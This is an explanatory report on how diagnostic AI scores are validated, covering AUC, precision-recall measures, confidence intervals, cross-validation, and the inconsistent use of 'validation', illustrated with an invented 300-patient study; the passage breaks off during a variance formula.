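# Validating a diagnostic AI score: AUC, cross-validation, thresholds and performance outside the development hospital

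## What does it mean to validate a diagnostic score?

A diagnostic AI score is a number that a machine-learning model gives a patient. The higher the number, the more likely the patient is to have a particular disease. Breast-screening programmes use such scores to sort mammograms, and gynaecologists can use one to decide which women with an ovarian tumour need cancer surgery. Validating a score means measuring how well it separates patients with the disease from those without it, in patients whose data were not used to build the model. The main difficulty is choosing those patients.

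### From a patient's data to a score

The input can be an image, a recording such as an electrocardiogram, or a list of measurements. With measurements the arithmetic is short. A logistic regression model, the traditional kind, multiplies each laboratory value (x₁, x₂ and so on) by a weight, adds the products, and squeezes the sum into a number between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

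Fitting the model means searching for weights that move the scores of patients with the disease towards 1 and the scores of the others towards 0. A neural network works similarly on images and recordings, but with far more weights. Pixel brightnesses or voltages pass through many layers of weighted sums, and the last layer gives one number. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) mentions a network used to look for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in electrocardiograms with a normal rhythm.

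The score a doctor sees is often a processed version of the model's output. Transpara, a commercial system for reading screening mammograms, gives a raw score from 0 to 98, according to *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness* (2025). The highest raw score in an examination determines its overall score from 1 to 10, and roughly a tenth of all examinations receive each overall score. Scores of 1 to 7 mean low risk, 8 and 9 intermediate risk, and 10 elevated risk. A woman with a 10 therefore has a mammogram among the most suspicious tenth, but she most likely does not have breast cancer, because only a small fraction of screened women do.

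To test a score, researchers need another way of deciding who has the disease, called the reference standard. It may be a biopsy, a panel of experts or a period of follow-up. Patients who have the disease according to the reference standard are cases, and those who don't are controls. In mammography, biopsy alone is not enough, because women whose images look normal do not have biopsies. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (2026) therefore counted the cancers that doctors found after calling women back for further tests and those found within 24 months of a negative screen.

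Reference standards contain errors too. *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti, 2024) advises against the term "ground truth" because the label in medicine may itself be uncertain. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes seven expert radiologists who looked for pneumonia in the same 100 chest X-rays. All seven agreed on 52. A score could look better or worse depending on which radiologist supplied the labels.

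### An invented study and its four outcomes

The running example is an invented study. One hospital gathers 300 patients, 60 cases and 240 controls according to the reference standard. Researchers build a model and report a five-fold cross-validated AUC of 0.90. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen case scores higher than a randomly chosen control. In five-fold cross-validation, the researchers fit the model five times, each time on four-fifths of the patients, and use it to score the remaining fifth.

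So that anyone can recompute the numbers, the example assumes that scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) among both cases and controls, with the same spread in each group. An AUC of 0.90 then means that the average case scores 1.81 standard deviations above the average control. Real scores seldom fit this pattern so neatly. In particular, scores often vary more among cases, because some cases are obvious and others barely visible.

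A score becomes a yes-or-no test once it has a threshold, and the hospital flags and acts on patients who score at or above it. Suppose the threshold is 0.97 standard deviations above the controls' average score, a value chosen only because it gives round numbers. The 300 patients then fall into four groups.

| | Cases | Controls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 48 true positives (TP) | 40 false positives (FP) | 88 |
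| Not flagged | 12 false negatives (FN) | 200 true negatives (TN) | 212 |
| Total | 60 | 240 | 300 |

Four proportions come out of this table:

- Sensitivity, the share of cases that the test flags: TP / (TP + FN) = 48/60 = 80%
- Specificity, the share of controls that the test does not flag: TN / (TN + FP) = 200/240 = 83%
- Prevalence, the share of tested patients who have the disease: (TP + FN) / all patients = 60/300 = 20%
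- Positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged patients who have the disease: TP / (TP + FP) = 48/88 = 55%

Sensitivity uses only the cases and specificity only the controls, so neither changes merely because a hospital tests more healthy people. PPV mixes the two groups and does change:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

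If the same test is used at a clinic where 5% of patients have the disease, its PPV falls from 55% to 20%, even if its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Among 1,000 patients at the clinic, the test flags 40 of the 50 who have the disease and about 158 of the 950 who don't. About four in five flagged patients there don't have the disease, compared with fewer than half at the first hospital.

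Accuracy, the share of patients classified correctly, is a poor substitute for these figures. At this threshold the test classifies 248 of the 300 patients correctly, or 83%. A test that flagged nobody would classify 240 correctly, or 80%, but would miss every patient with the disease.

### Why the development data flatter a model

If researchers fit a model to all 300 patients and test it on the same 300, the result will almost always look too good. This is because of overfitting, where the model picks up chance patterns in these patients along with the real signs of disease.

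For example, suppose the hospital records 1,000 measurements per patient, none of them related to the disease. By chance, about 50 will differ significantly between cases and controls at the usual 5% level. A model that puts weight on those 50 will separate the 60 cases from the 240 controls rather well. The differences will disappear in the next 300 patients, and the model will do no better than chance.

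Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, measured how much AUC is inflated when a model is scored on the patients used to fit it. They used data from 20,207 trauma patients, 3,089 of whom died in hospital within 28 days, and predicted death from four real predictors (age, sex, blood pressure and a coma scale) and ten pure noise variables. With all the data, the model reached an AUC of 0.815. They then drew smaller samples, from 200 to 10,000 patients, refitted the model 500 times, and scored it each time on the same patients used to fit it. In small samples the AUC ranged from 0.7 to just under 1 and averaged well above 0.815. In very large samples the excess nearly disappeared.

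That excess is called optimism, the amount by which a performance estimate exceeds the model's true performance in new patients from the same population. Optimism tends to be large in studies as small as the invented one, which has 60 cases. Its model may also have far more than 14 inputs. Developers can limit overfitting by, for example, penalising large weights or dropping inputs, and *Beyond AUC* (2026), a guide for cancer doctors, lists several such methods. None of them makes it safe to judge a model on the patients used to develop it.

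### Same hospital, other hospitals, live care

Testing on new patients removes the flattery, but "new" can mean several things, and each sort of new patient answers a different question.

Internal validation tests whether the score works in new patients from the same source, and it can detect overfitting. Researchers hold back part of their data, or use cross-validation or another scheme that refits the model on resampled patients. The held-back patients went to the same hospital, were scanned on the same machines and were diagnosed by the same doctors as the rest of the cohort. Authors sometimes call a randomly chosen held-back group "independent", but Collins and colleagues reject the term as a misnomer because both groups come from one dataset.

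External validation means testing a finished model on patients from another place, period or setting. Researchers developed ADNEX, an ovarian tumour model, using data from 5,909 patients recruited between 1999 and 2012. A later study applied it to 894 women recruited between 2015 and 2019, of whom 434 had a malignant tumour, and Van Calster, Collins and colleagues calculate an AUC of 0.91 from those data. That is strong evidence about the women in that study, nearly half of whom had cancer, but women with tumours found at a local clinic are a different population, because most of them do not have cancer.

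Both kinds of test above can use stored records of patients whose diagnoses are already known. A prospective study tests the score in live care. Researchers enrol patients and run the score on them going forward, following a plan fixed beforehand. Only this kind of study shows whether the score arrives in time, how often an image is unusable, and what doctors do when they disagree with the score. If the study also compares care with the score against care without it, it can show whether patients end up healthier.

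Good results on one question do not answer the others. A prospective study at the hospital that built the model may go very well without showing how the model would perform in another city. The invented study has addressed only the question about the same source.

Many studies stop at internal validation. *Image-Based Artificial Intelligence for Predicting Malignant Transformation of Oral Potentially Malignant Disorders* (2026) reviewed 16 studies of models that predict which suspicious patches in the mouth will turn into cancer. Nine used only internal cross-validation, seven reported some external validation, and one was prospective. The review preferred external cohorts from another centre but accepted any cohort not used in development, so the seven may include models tested only at the centre that developed them.

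An AI device can get regulatory clearance without being tested on patient outcomes. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared by December 5, 2025. Lunde could link 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered prospective trial, and 3 to a study of outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. The search would have missed trials that nobody registered or published, and not every device on the list gives a diagnostic score. But even if the search missed nine trials for each one it found, about three-quarters of the devices would have none.

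### Two meanings of "validation"

Research papers use "validation" in two senses. In machine learning, it usually means a step in building the model. *Data Set Terminology of Deep Learning in Medicine* (Walston, Seki and colleagues, 2024) traces this usage to definitions that Ripley set down in 1996, in which developers fit the model on a training set, choose between versions of it on a validation set, and measure the final version on a test set. In medicine, "validation" had long meant the last of these steps, the check on a finished tool.

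The two usages came into conflict when medical journals began publishing deep learning studies. A well-known 2016 *JAMA* paper on detecting diabetic eye disease used "tuning set" for what engineers call the validation set, and "validation set" for what they call the test set. A team that later tried to reproduce the work switched back to the engineers' terms. As a result, "validation set" means the data used for final evaluation in the original paper, but the data used for tuning in the replication.

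Kim, Jang and colleagues (2020), in *Inconsistency in the use of the term "validation"*, examined how 201 papers on deep learning for diagnosis from medical images used the word. Three-quarters of the papers were published in 2018. "Validation" meant tuning in 118 papers (58.7%), testing in 74 (36.8%) and both in 9 (4.5%). The share using it for tuning was nearly the same in medical journals (58.8%) as in other journals (58.3%), so the figures don't support the explanation that doctors and engineers use the word differently.

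The mix-up matters because the two numbers are not equally trustworthy. If a team trains 50 versions of a model and keeps the one with the highest AUC on its tuning set, that AUC is partly luck, because the best of 50 versions tends to be one that happened to suit those patients. If the paper then reports it as the "validation AUC", a doctor may take it for the result of an independent test. Kim and colleagues did not measure how often this misleads readers, but they found that 68 of the 201 papers had no held-out test data.

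Since that survey, guideline writers have tried to clear up the problem, but they recommend different terms. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a reporting guideline for prediction models, uses "evaluation" for the final check. Tejani and colleagues discourage "validation" and prefer "internal testing" and "external testing". Walston and colleagues would keep "validation set" in the engineers' sense, with "tuning set" as an alternative. Papers from 2026 still use "external validation", so a reader has to check each time which data the term refers to.

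Collins, Dhiman and colleagues warn that people may wrongly take the word "validated" as a sign of approval for clinical use, when it may mean only that someone ran a study, possibly with poor results. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues argued in 2023 that no model is ever validated for good, since patients, equipment and medical practice differ between places and change over time. On that view, it is more useful to report which patients the score was tested on, where and when, and how well it performed.

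In this report, "validation" has its medical meaning, a test of a model that its developers have finished choosing, and is labelled "internal" or "external". The data that developers use to choose between versions are called the tuning set. "Cross-validation" is the standard term for a procedure that can be used either to choose a model or to test one. A reader who knows only that the invented study reported a "five-fold cross-validated AUC of 0.90" cannot tell which its researchers did.

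## What does an AUC say, and how precisely can a study measure it?

In the invented study, the AUC of 0.90 is the chance that a random case scores higher than a random control. It is also the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, hence the name "area under the curve". Many papers call the same number the AUROC or "c statistic". The ROC curve shows how a test performs at every possible threshold, so researchers can draw it before choosing one.

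### Drawing the curve for seven patients

Suppose a model scores seven patients, three cases and four controls. The rows below list them from the highest score to the lowest, and each row gives the result when the threshold equals that patient's score.

| Score | Patient | Sensitivity | Share of controls flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | Case | 1/3 | 0/4 |
| 0.75 | Control | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 0.60 | Case | 2/3 | 1/4 |
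| 0.45 | Control | 2/3 | 2/4 |
| 0.40 | Case | 3/3 | 2/4 |
| 0.20 | Control | 3/3 | 3/4 |
| 0.10 | Control | 3/3 | 4/4 |

Every row is a point on the curve. The vertical axis is sensitivity, and the horizontal axis is the share of controls flagged, which equals 1 minus specificity. The curve starts at the bottom left, where the test flags nobody, and ends at the top right, where it flags everybody. Lowering the threshold past a case moves the curve up by a third, and lowering it past a control moves the curve right by a quarter. If the three cases had the three highest scores, the curve would climb straight to the top left corner, and the area under it would be 1. A score unrelated to the disease follows the diagonal on average, with an area of 0.5.

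The area for these seven patients divides into four vertical strips, one for each control. Each strip is a quarter wide, and its height is the share of cases that score higher than that control. The heights are 1/3, 2/3, 1 and 1, so the area is (1/3 + 2/3 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.75.

Counting pairs gives the same answer. Three cases and four controls make 12 pairs. The case at 0.90 outscores all four controls, the case at 0.60 outscores three and the case at 0.40 outscores two. That is 9 pairs out of 12, or 0.75. The two calculations always agree because they add up the same comparisons:

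AUC = (pairs in which the case scores higher + ½ × tied pairs) / (cases × controls)

If the control at 0.45 had scored 0.40 instead, it would have tied with the lowest case, making the count 9.5 and the AUC 0.79. The invented study has 60 × 240 = 14,400 pairs, so an AUC of 0.90 means the case has the higher score in 12,960 of them.

### What the ranking leaves out

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing all seven scores by 100 lowers the highest to 0.009 but leaves the AUC at 0.75. Van Calster and colleagues apply the same division to the ovarian tumour model ADNEX. Its AUC would not change, but doctors using the divided scores would advise even a woman at extremely high risk of cancer against advanced surgery.

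So the AUC doesn't measure calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies of disease. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) gives an example in which one set of scores for 5,000 examples is converted into several different sets of probabilities, all with an AUC of 0.825. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) points out that even a model that ranks patients perfectly can give a 10% risk to patients of whom 40% have the event. An AUC of 0.90 therefore doesn't show that a patient with a score of 0.3 has a 30% chance of disease.

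The AUC gives every misordered pair of a case and a control the same weight. A case scored too low may go home with an untreated cancer, while a control scored too high may have one unnecessary scan. Measures such as net benefit account for this difference in harm.

An AUC also doesn't determine how well a model performs at the threshold a hospital uses. Suppose a second model has the same AUC of 0.90 as the invented study's model, but its scores vary twice as much among cases as among controls. If the hospital can tolerate flagging only 5% of controls, the original model finds 57% of cases (34 of 60) and the second finds 73% (44 of 60). If the hospital is willing to flag half of the controls, the original model finds more cases, 97% against 92%. The two ROC curves cross, but the AUCs are equal because each averages sensitivity over all false-positive rates.

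This is why Van Calster and colleagues hold that no AUC, however high, is enough to call a model useful. Usefulness depends on what doctors do with a flag and what they would have done without it. A score with an AUC of 0.70 might be worth having if it decides who gets a cheap, harmless blood test, while one with an AUC of 0.95 might change nothing if every patient goes on to have a biopsy anyway. Pinker (2018), in *Reporting accuracy of rare event classifiers*, raised the same problem about a deep learning system that used hospital records to predict death within 24 hours, with an AUC of 0.95. Pinker wrote that researchers generally regard this AUC as good, but that its clinical meaning is unclear.

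Many papers describe AUC values with adjectives. White, Parsons and colleagues (2023) collected some of the published scales in *Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models*. Depending on the scale, an AUC of 0.85 is "excellent" or "good", and an AUC of 0.65 is "acceptable" or "poor". White and colleagues found no clear origin or scientific basis for the cut-offs, only a preference for round numbers.

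### The dispute over rare diseases

Many researchers think the AUC is especially misleading when few patients have the disease, because the ROC curve's horizontal axis shows false positives as a fraction of all controls. When there are very many controls, even a large number of false positives may move the curve only slightly to the right.

*ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations for radiologists (Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues, 2025), describes a cleared product for detecting unsuspected pulmonary embolisms (clots in the lung) with a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 95%. At a centre where only 3% of scans show such a clot, 63% of its alarms are false, for the same reason that the invented test's PPV fell at the clinic with 5% prevalence. The ROC plot does not show this percentage, and the product's point on it, at 94% sensitivity and 5% of controls flagged, lies close to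 the best corner.

The proposed remedy is the precision-recall curve, which plots PPV (precision) against sensitivity (recall) as the threshold falls. A common summary of the area under this curve (the AUPRC) is average precision, the mean of the PPVs found by setting the threshold at each case's score in turn. For the seven patients, the PPVs are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/5, which average 0.76. If ten identical controls replace each control, the AUC stays at 0.75 because each case still outscores the same share of controls. The PPVs become 1/1, 2/12 and 3/23, and average precision drops to 0.43.

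A score that ranks no better than chance has an average precision roughly equal to the prevalence, so the baseline also falls, from 0.43 to 0.07 in this example. *Model validation in machine learning* compares two larger cohorts with equal ranking ability and finds an average precision of 0.918 at a prevalence of 50% and 0.463 at 5%. Readers therefore need to know the prevalence to interpret average precision, and can't compare it between cohorts with different prevalences.

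*Consecutive prediction of adverse maternal outcomes of preeclampsia*, a study of women with dangerously high blood pressure in pregnancy, used the precision-recall area because serious complications were rare and a model with a high AUC could still have poor sensitivity. *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) reports both the AUC and the precision-recall area. It notes that a score with a high AUC can have low precision among the top-ranked patients, and that a score with a moderate AUC can still substantially concentrate true cases at the top of the list.

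Van Calster and colleagues advise against using the precision-recall area. Their overview of 32 performance measures, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (*The Lancet Digital Health*, December 2025), recommends that studies report the AUC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit, and a plot of the predicted probabilities for cases and for controls.

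Van Calster and colleagues argue that the AUC is not inflated when a disease is rare. It measures how well the score separates cases from controls, which does not depend on how many controls there are. The precision-recall area is usually lower because it mixes separation and prevalence into a number with no clear interpretation. It also leaves out true negatives, the healthy people whom the test correctly identifies, and sparing them an intervention matters in medicine. Above all, the harm done by an error depends on the decision being made, not on how common the disease is. False alarms may do little harm in a rare disease, while a common disease may have a dangerous treatment. They make no claim about tasks such as finding lesions within an image, where true negatives cannot be counted.

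McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, worked out what separates the two measures mathematically. Set the threshold t at the score of each case in turn, and write FPR(t) for the share of controls flagged there. Then:

AUC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − prevalence) × average of [FPR(t) / share of all patients flagged at t]

The AUC and the AUPRC are calculated from the same false positives, but the AUPRC divides each one by the share of patients flagged at that threshold. That share is small at high thresholds, so the AUPRC gives more weight to false positives among the highest-scoring patients.

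In the seven-patient example, the model ranks the case at 0.60 one place below the control at 0.75, and the case at 0.40 one place below the control at 0.45. Swapping either pair raises the AUC from 0.75 to 0.83, but average precision rises by 0.11 for the upper pair and only 0.05 for the lower pair. If missed cases are the main worry, the low-scoring case is the one to fix, yet fixing it improves the AUPRC less. McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between the measures should depend on the intended use of the score, and that rarity alone is no reason to prefer the AUPRC.

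McDermott and colleagues also found that selecting models by AUPRC can be unfair to patient groups with lower prevalence. They simulated two groups with prevalences of 5% and 1%, then improved a model step by step, each time keeping the change that most raised the overall measure. When that measure was AUC, the model improved for both groups. When it was AUPRC, the 5% group gained far more, and in the more realistic version of the experiment the model became worse at ranking patients in the 1% group. Tests on four public datasets gave mixed results where the groups had similar prevalences, and showed the same bias where prevalences differed more. The team then used a language model to help search more than 1.5 million papers for the source of the belief that AUPRC is better for rare outcomes. Authors often stated this belief without a citation or credited it to papers that had not argued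 it.

Direct replies to the *Lancet Digital Health* paper are hard to find, but some papers still defend the precision-recall area. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026), about a rare heart-rhythm disorder, uses average precision to choose between models and reports the AUC beside it. One reason it gives is that the disorder is rare, an argument McDermott and colleagues have answered. Another is that a screening tool operates at the top of the ranked list, so mistakes there matter most. McDermott and colleagues' criticism does not undermine this reason, which concerns how the score is used.

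The pathology study *Benchmarking Open-Source Pathology Foundation Models for Breast Cancer Biomarker Prediction* treats the AUPRC as essential. Its example is HER2, a protein that guides breast cancer treatment and was present in about 21% of slides. The models had AUCs of 0.71 to 0.74, which look passable, and AUPRCs of 0.41 to 0.45, but at the default threshold they found only 7% to 8% of the positive slides. This low sensitivity reveals an alarming problem, but it is a weak argument for the AUPRC. Like the AUC, the AUPRC depends only on how the models rank the slides, so moving the threshold would change the sensitivity without changing either area.

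*Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), a report on a competition to detect early cancer in Barrett's oesophagus, argues that neither the area under the ROC curve nor the area under the precision-recall curve is always preferable, and that neither shows how many false alarms a clinic will have to deal with. The most useful figures for estimating false alarms are the sensitivity and PPV at the chosen threshold, calculated for the clinic's own prevalence. Reporting these alongside the AUC addresses the strongest objection to it. Other ways of combining precision and recall into a single number have problems too. *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently* (2025) compared the F score with net benefit in a cancer detection scenario and found that the two could rank tests differently.

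Another proposal, which goes back at least to a 1989 paper by McClish, is to measure only part of the area under the ROC curve. If doctors would never accept a sensitivity below 80%, they can calculate only the area for sensitivities from 80% to 100%. In the invented study this partial AUC is about 0.13 out of a possible 0.20, or an average specificity of 65% over that range. Van Calster and colleagues object that a minimum sensitivity has no fixed meaning, because the threshold needed to reach it may be sensible in one population and absurd in another. A partial AUC also loses the full AUC's simple interpretation as the chance of ranking a pair correctly. *Partial VOROS* (2025) instead builds the costs of errors, a minimum precision and a limit on capacity into the measure, so someone has to state them.

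### How far chance can move an AUC

The same model would have a slightly different AUC in another 300 patients from the same hospital. The standard error is the typical size of that chance variation. In 1982, Hanley and McNeil published a formula for calculating it from only the AUC (A), the number of cases (n₁) and the number of controls (n₀).

SE = √{ [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁ × n₀) }

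Q₁ is the chance that two random cases both outscore one random control, and Q₂ is the chance that one random case outscores two random controls. Hanley and McNeil approximate them as Q₁ = A / (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A).

In the invented study, A is 0.90, so A² is 0.81, Q₁ is 0.818 and Q₂ is 0.853. The three terms in the square brackets are 0.09, 0.48 and 10.19, which add up to 10.76. Dividing this sum by 14,400 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.027. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of 0.90, from about 0.85 to 0.95. If many teams repeated the study and calculated an interval this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true AUC.

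The approximations for Q₁ and Q₂ assume a particular skewed shape for the scores. With the equal bell curves of the running example, a direct calculation gives a standard error of about 0.022, so the Hanley-McNeil interval is somewhat wider than it needs to be here. Erring toward a wider interval is reasonable, since real scores are seldom so regular.

Each fold of the five-fold cross-validation holds only 12 cases and 48 controls. The same formula gives a standard error of 0.06 for one fold, more than twice that for the full sample, so fold AUCs of 0.82 and 0.97 in the same study would not be unusual. The interval for one fold would run from 0.78 to 1.02, although an AUC cannot exceed 1. This happens because the usual interval assumes symmetrical errors, which is wrong near the top of the scale in small samples.

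The number of cases limits precision most in this study, because cases are the smaller group. The AUC is the average, over the 60 cases, of the share of controls that each case outscores. Adding controls measures each share more exactly but adds no cases to the average. Doubling the controls to 480 lowers the standard error only from 0.0273 to 0.0270, and even unlimited controls would leave it near 0.0267. Doubling the cases to 120 lowers it to 0.020. A study of 100,000 patients may thus have measured its AUC imprecisely if only 60 of them had the disease. By contrast, the ADNEX study, with 434 cases and 460 controls, has an interval of 0.89 to 0.93.

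DeLong's method, published in 1988, uses the actual scores and so needs no assumption about their shape. For each case, calculate the share of controls that it outscores. For each control, calculate the share of cases that outscore it. The variance of the AUC, which is the square of its standard error, is then:

variance of the case shares / number of cases + variance of the control shares / number of controls

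In the seven-patient example, the case shares are 1, 3/4 and 2/4, and the control shares are 1/3, 2/3, 1 and 1. The variances of these two sets are 0.0625 and 0.102, so the variance of the AUC is 0.0625/3 + 0.102/4 = 0.046 and the standard error is 0.22. With a standard error this large, the AUC of 0.75 is compatible with both a useless score and an almost perfect one.

DeLong's method is especially helpful for comparing two models tested on the same patients, and Klontzas and colleagues recommend it for that. An unusually hard set of cases lowers both AUCs, so much of the chance variation cancels in the difference. Suppose each AUC has a standard error of 0.027 and the errors have a correlation of 0.7. The standard error of the difference is then 0.021. Treating the models as if they had been tested on separate patients would give 0.039. A gap of 0.05 between the AUCs would be statistically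 significant in the correct, paired analysis but fall well short in the unpaired one.

The bootstrap uses repeated sampling instead of the formula. A computer draws 300 patients at random from the original 300, putting each one back after drawing, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It calculates the AUC in the new sample and repeats the process, often 1,000 times. The interval is the middle 95% of the results, so its limits can never exceed 1. Van Calster and colleagues used 1,000 samples for the ADNEX figures. The method also works for sensitivity, average precision and almost any other measure. If patients contribute several images each, the computer must draw patients rather than images, because two images of the same person carry less information than images of two people.

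All three methods treat the model as fixed and estimate only how much the AUC would vary with other test patients. O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, point out that DeLong's formula covers only the uncertainty from the patients evaluated. A cross-validated AUC also varies with the patients used for fitting, so the range of 0.85 to 0.95 strictly applies only to one frozen model tested on 300 new patients. These intervals also don't correct errors in the study's design. If the reference standard mislabels patients, or if the test patients influenced the model, more data will only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

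### The AUCs that reach print

Abstracts often give an AUC without an interval. White and colleagues used a text-extraction program to search more than 19 million abstracts in a July 2022 download of PubMed, a database of medical papers, and found AUCs in 96,986 of them. Of the 306,888 values extracted, 92,529 were the upper or lower limits of intervals. Since limits normally come in pairs, only about one AUC in five had an interval beside it, though some full papers probably gave intervals that their abstracts left out. The search also found intervals with upper limits above 1, an interval that ran from 0 to 1, and an abstract whose "highest" AUC was 0.5, which is no better than chance.

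A missing interval is more serious when the published AUC is the best of many. Suppose a team tries 20 models on the invented cohort, each with a true AUC of 0.85 and a standard error of 0.032. If their errors were independent, the best of the 20 would show an AUC of about 0.91 on average. The models are tested on the same patients, so their errors are correlated. With a correlation of 0.8, the best would still average 0.88. A reader who sees only that figure can't tell that about 0.03 of it is luck, even if it comes with a correct interval for a single model.

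To look for signs of such selection, White and colleagues sorted the AUCs into bins 0.01 wide and compared the counts with a smooth curve. They found too many values just above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, where the published scales move from one adjective to the next, and too few just below. The discrepancy involved thousands of results. If researchers simply reported what they found, the counts should rise and fall gradually. The pattern remained when they kept only the highest AUC in each abstract. Hand checks suggested that the program was reliable, as it identified 98% of the 108 abstracts with AUCs in a random sample.

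A team can get its AUC to a target like 0.8 in many ways. White and colleagues list fitting hundreds of models on different sets of inputs, removing patients who are hard to classify, collecting data until the AUC is high enough, choosing a lucky random split, and rounding 0.79 up to 0.8. Researchers can do some of these without intending to deceive, because they believe they are following standard practice.

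Journals could produce the same pattern by rejecting papers with lower AUCs. White and colleagues checked this by looking separately at *PLOS ONE*, which does not select papers for impact or novelty, and found a similar excess above 0.8. This suggests that the excess comes from authors' choices, which may include not submitting a disappointing model anywhere. The histogram doesn't show which individual papers are affected, and it covers only abstracts, where authors tend to put their best results.

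Reviews of single diseases also find high AUCs over-represented, but the test they usually use can suggest publication bias where there is none. *Early warning of postoperative recurrence in trigeminal neuralgia* reviewed models that predict whether severe facial pain will return after surgery. It pooled the AUCs that 19 studies had measured on their training data, which ranged from 0.726 to 0.991. It plotted the AUCs against their precision, found the plot lopsided towards high values, and concluded that publication bias was present. But the standard error of an AUC shrinks as the AUC approaches 1. With 60 cases and 240 controls, it is 0.039 at an AUC of 0.75 and 0.016 at 0.97, so the plot would be somewhat lopsided even if every study were published. The jumps at round numbers are better evidence of selection, because no property of the AUC itself would cause them. White and colleagues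 suspect that this selection explains part of the drop in performance when other researchers test a published model on new patients.

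## What does five-fold cross-validation estimate?

The researchers in the invented study have only 300 patients and want to use all of them both to build the score and to test it. Five-fold cross-validation lets them do this without testing any model on a patient whose data were used to fit it. The drawback is that the resulting AUC of 0.90 isn't the AUC of any single model.

### Five models tested, a sixth one shipped

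The procedure has six steps:

1. Divide the 300 patients at random into five groups of 60, called folds. Put 12 cases and 48 controls in each fold, so that every fold has the cohort's prevalence of 20%. This balancing is known as stratification.
2. Set fold 1 aside and fit a model to the other 240 patients.
3. Use that model to score the 60 patients in fold 1, and calculate their AUC.
4. Do the same for folds 2 to 5, fitting a new model from scratch each time.
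5. Average the five AUCs.
6. Fit a sixth model to all 300 patients, and ship that one.

Suppose the five AUCs are 0.82, 0.97, 0.91, 0.88 and 0.92. The paper reports their average, 0.90. Step 2 must repeat everything that learns from the patients' data, including the choice of inputs, or information leaks from the test fold into the model.

The researchers fit the sixth model to all 300 patients, which leaves none to test it on. They discard the five models they did test and assume that the sixth, built the same way from slightly more data, performs about as well.

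### What the 0.90 refers to

If many teams each collected 300 patients from this hospital and followed the same recipe, each would ship a different model, and some would rank new patients better than others. Cross-validation estimates the average performance of models built by this recipe from 240 patients, 80% of the sample. The shipped model's performance differs from that average because it was trained on all 300 patients and is only one of the models the recipe could have produced.

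The extra data used to fit the shipped model usually help. In an example with heart attack patients in *Bootstrapping the Cross-Validation Estimate* (2023), the AUC of a model with 91 inputs rises from 0.711 when it is fitted to 196 patients to 0.771 when it is fitted to 587. Five-fold cross-validation on 326 of these patients would fit each model to about 261. The AUC is 0.729 at 261 patients and 0.743 at 326, so cross-validation would understate the shipped model's AUC by about 0.014. This gap is small compared with the chance error, since the 95% interval around 0.729 runs from 0.660 to 0.798. The gap can be larger for models that pick a few inputs out of very many. Ten folds shrink it because each model is fitted to 90% of the patients.

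The difference between one model and the average is harder to deal with. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2022) proved in *Cross-validation* that, given the patients' measurements, the cross-validation estimate is statistically independent of the true error of the model fitted to those patients. The proof is for ordinary linear regression, where the outcome is a number and errors are squared.

The proof uses a classical result about linear regression. If the noise in the outcomes follows a bell curve, the fitted weights are independent of the residuals, the gaps between the observed and fitted outcomes. The model's true error on new patients depends only on the weights. The cross-validation estimate depends only on the residuals, so it carries no information about whether this sample produced good or bad weights.

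Bates and colleagues restate the theorem with two datasets that have the same measurements but separately drawn outcomes. Cross-validation on one dataset estimates the error of the model fitted to either dataset equally well. It estimates the average error across many possible samples more accurately than the error of either model.

The theorem doesn't cover penalised models, neural networks or the AUC. In simulations with logistic regression, Bates and colleagues found that the estimate did follow the error of the model at hand, but only weakly, and was slightly closer to the average error. The difference also shrinks when there are many patients per input, because different samples then produce nearly the same model. The invented study has only 60 cases. If its recipe gives an average AUC of 0.90 but this sample produced a model with a true AUC of 0.86, cross-validation would probably not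 reveal it.

A developer choosing between two recipes needs to know their average performance, but a hospital about to install the sixth model needs to know how that particular model performs.

### Why the usual intervals are too narrow

The usual confidence interval for a cross-validated error rate treats the patients' errors as independent. Bates and colleagues tested this in a simulation with 90 observations and 1,000 features, of which only four affected the outcome. They fitted a logistic regression that drops most features and ran ten-fold cross-validation. The intervals missed the true error rate 31% of the time instead of the intended 10%, and would have needed to be about 1.6 times as wide.

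The errors are not independent, because cross-validation uses every patient for both fitting and testing. The same model scores all the patients in a fold, so a poor model makes all their scores worse. When two patients are in different folds, each patient's data helped fit the model that scored the other. In five-fold cross-validation, any two of the models also share 180 of their 240 training patients.

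Very weak correlations are enough to cause trouble. Write a₁ for the variance of one patient's error, a₂ for the covariance between two patients in the same fold, and a₃ for the covariance between two patients in different folds. With 300 patients and five folds, the variance of the average error is:

variance = a₁/300 + (59/300) × a₂ + (240/300) × a₃

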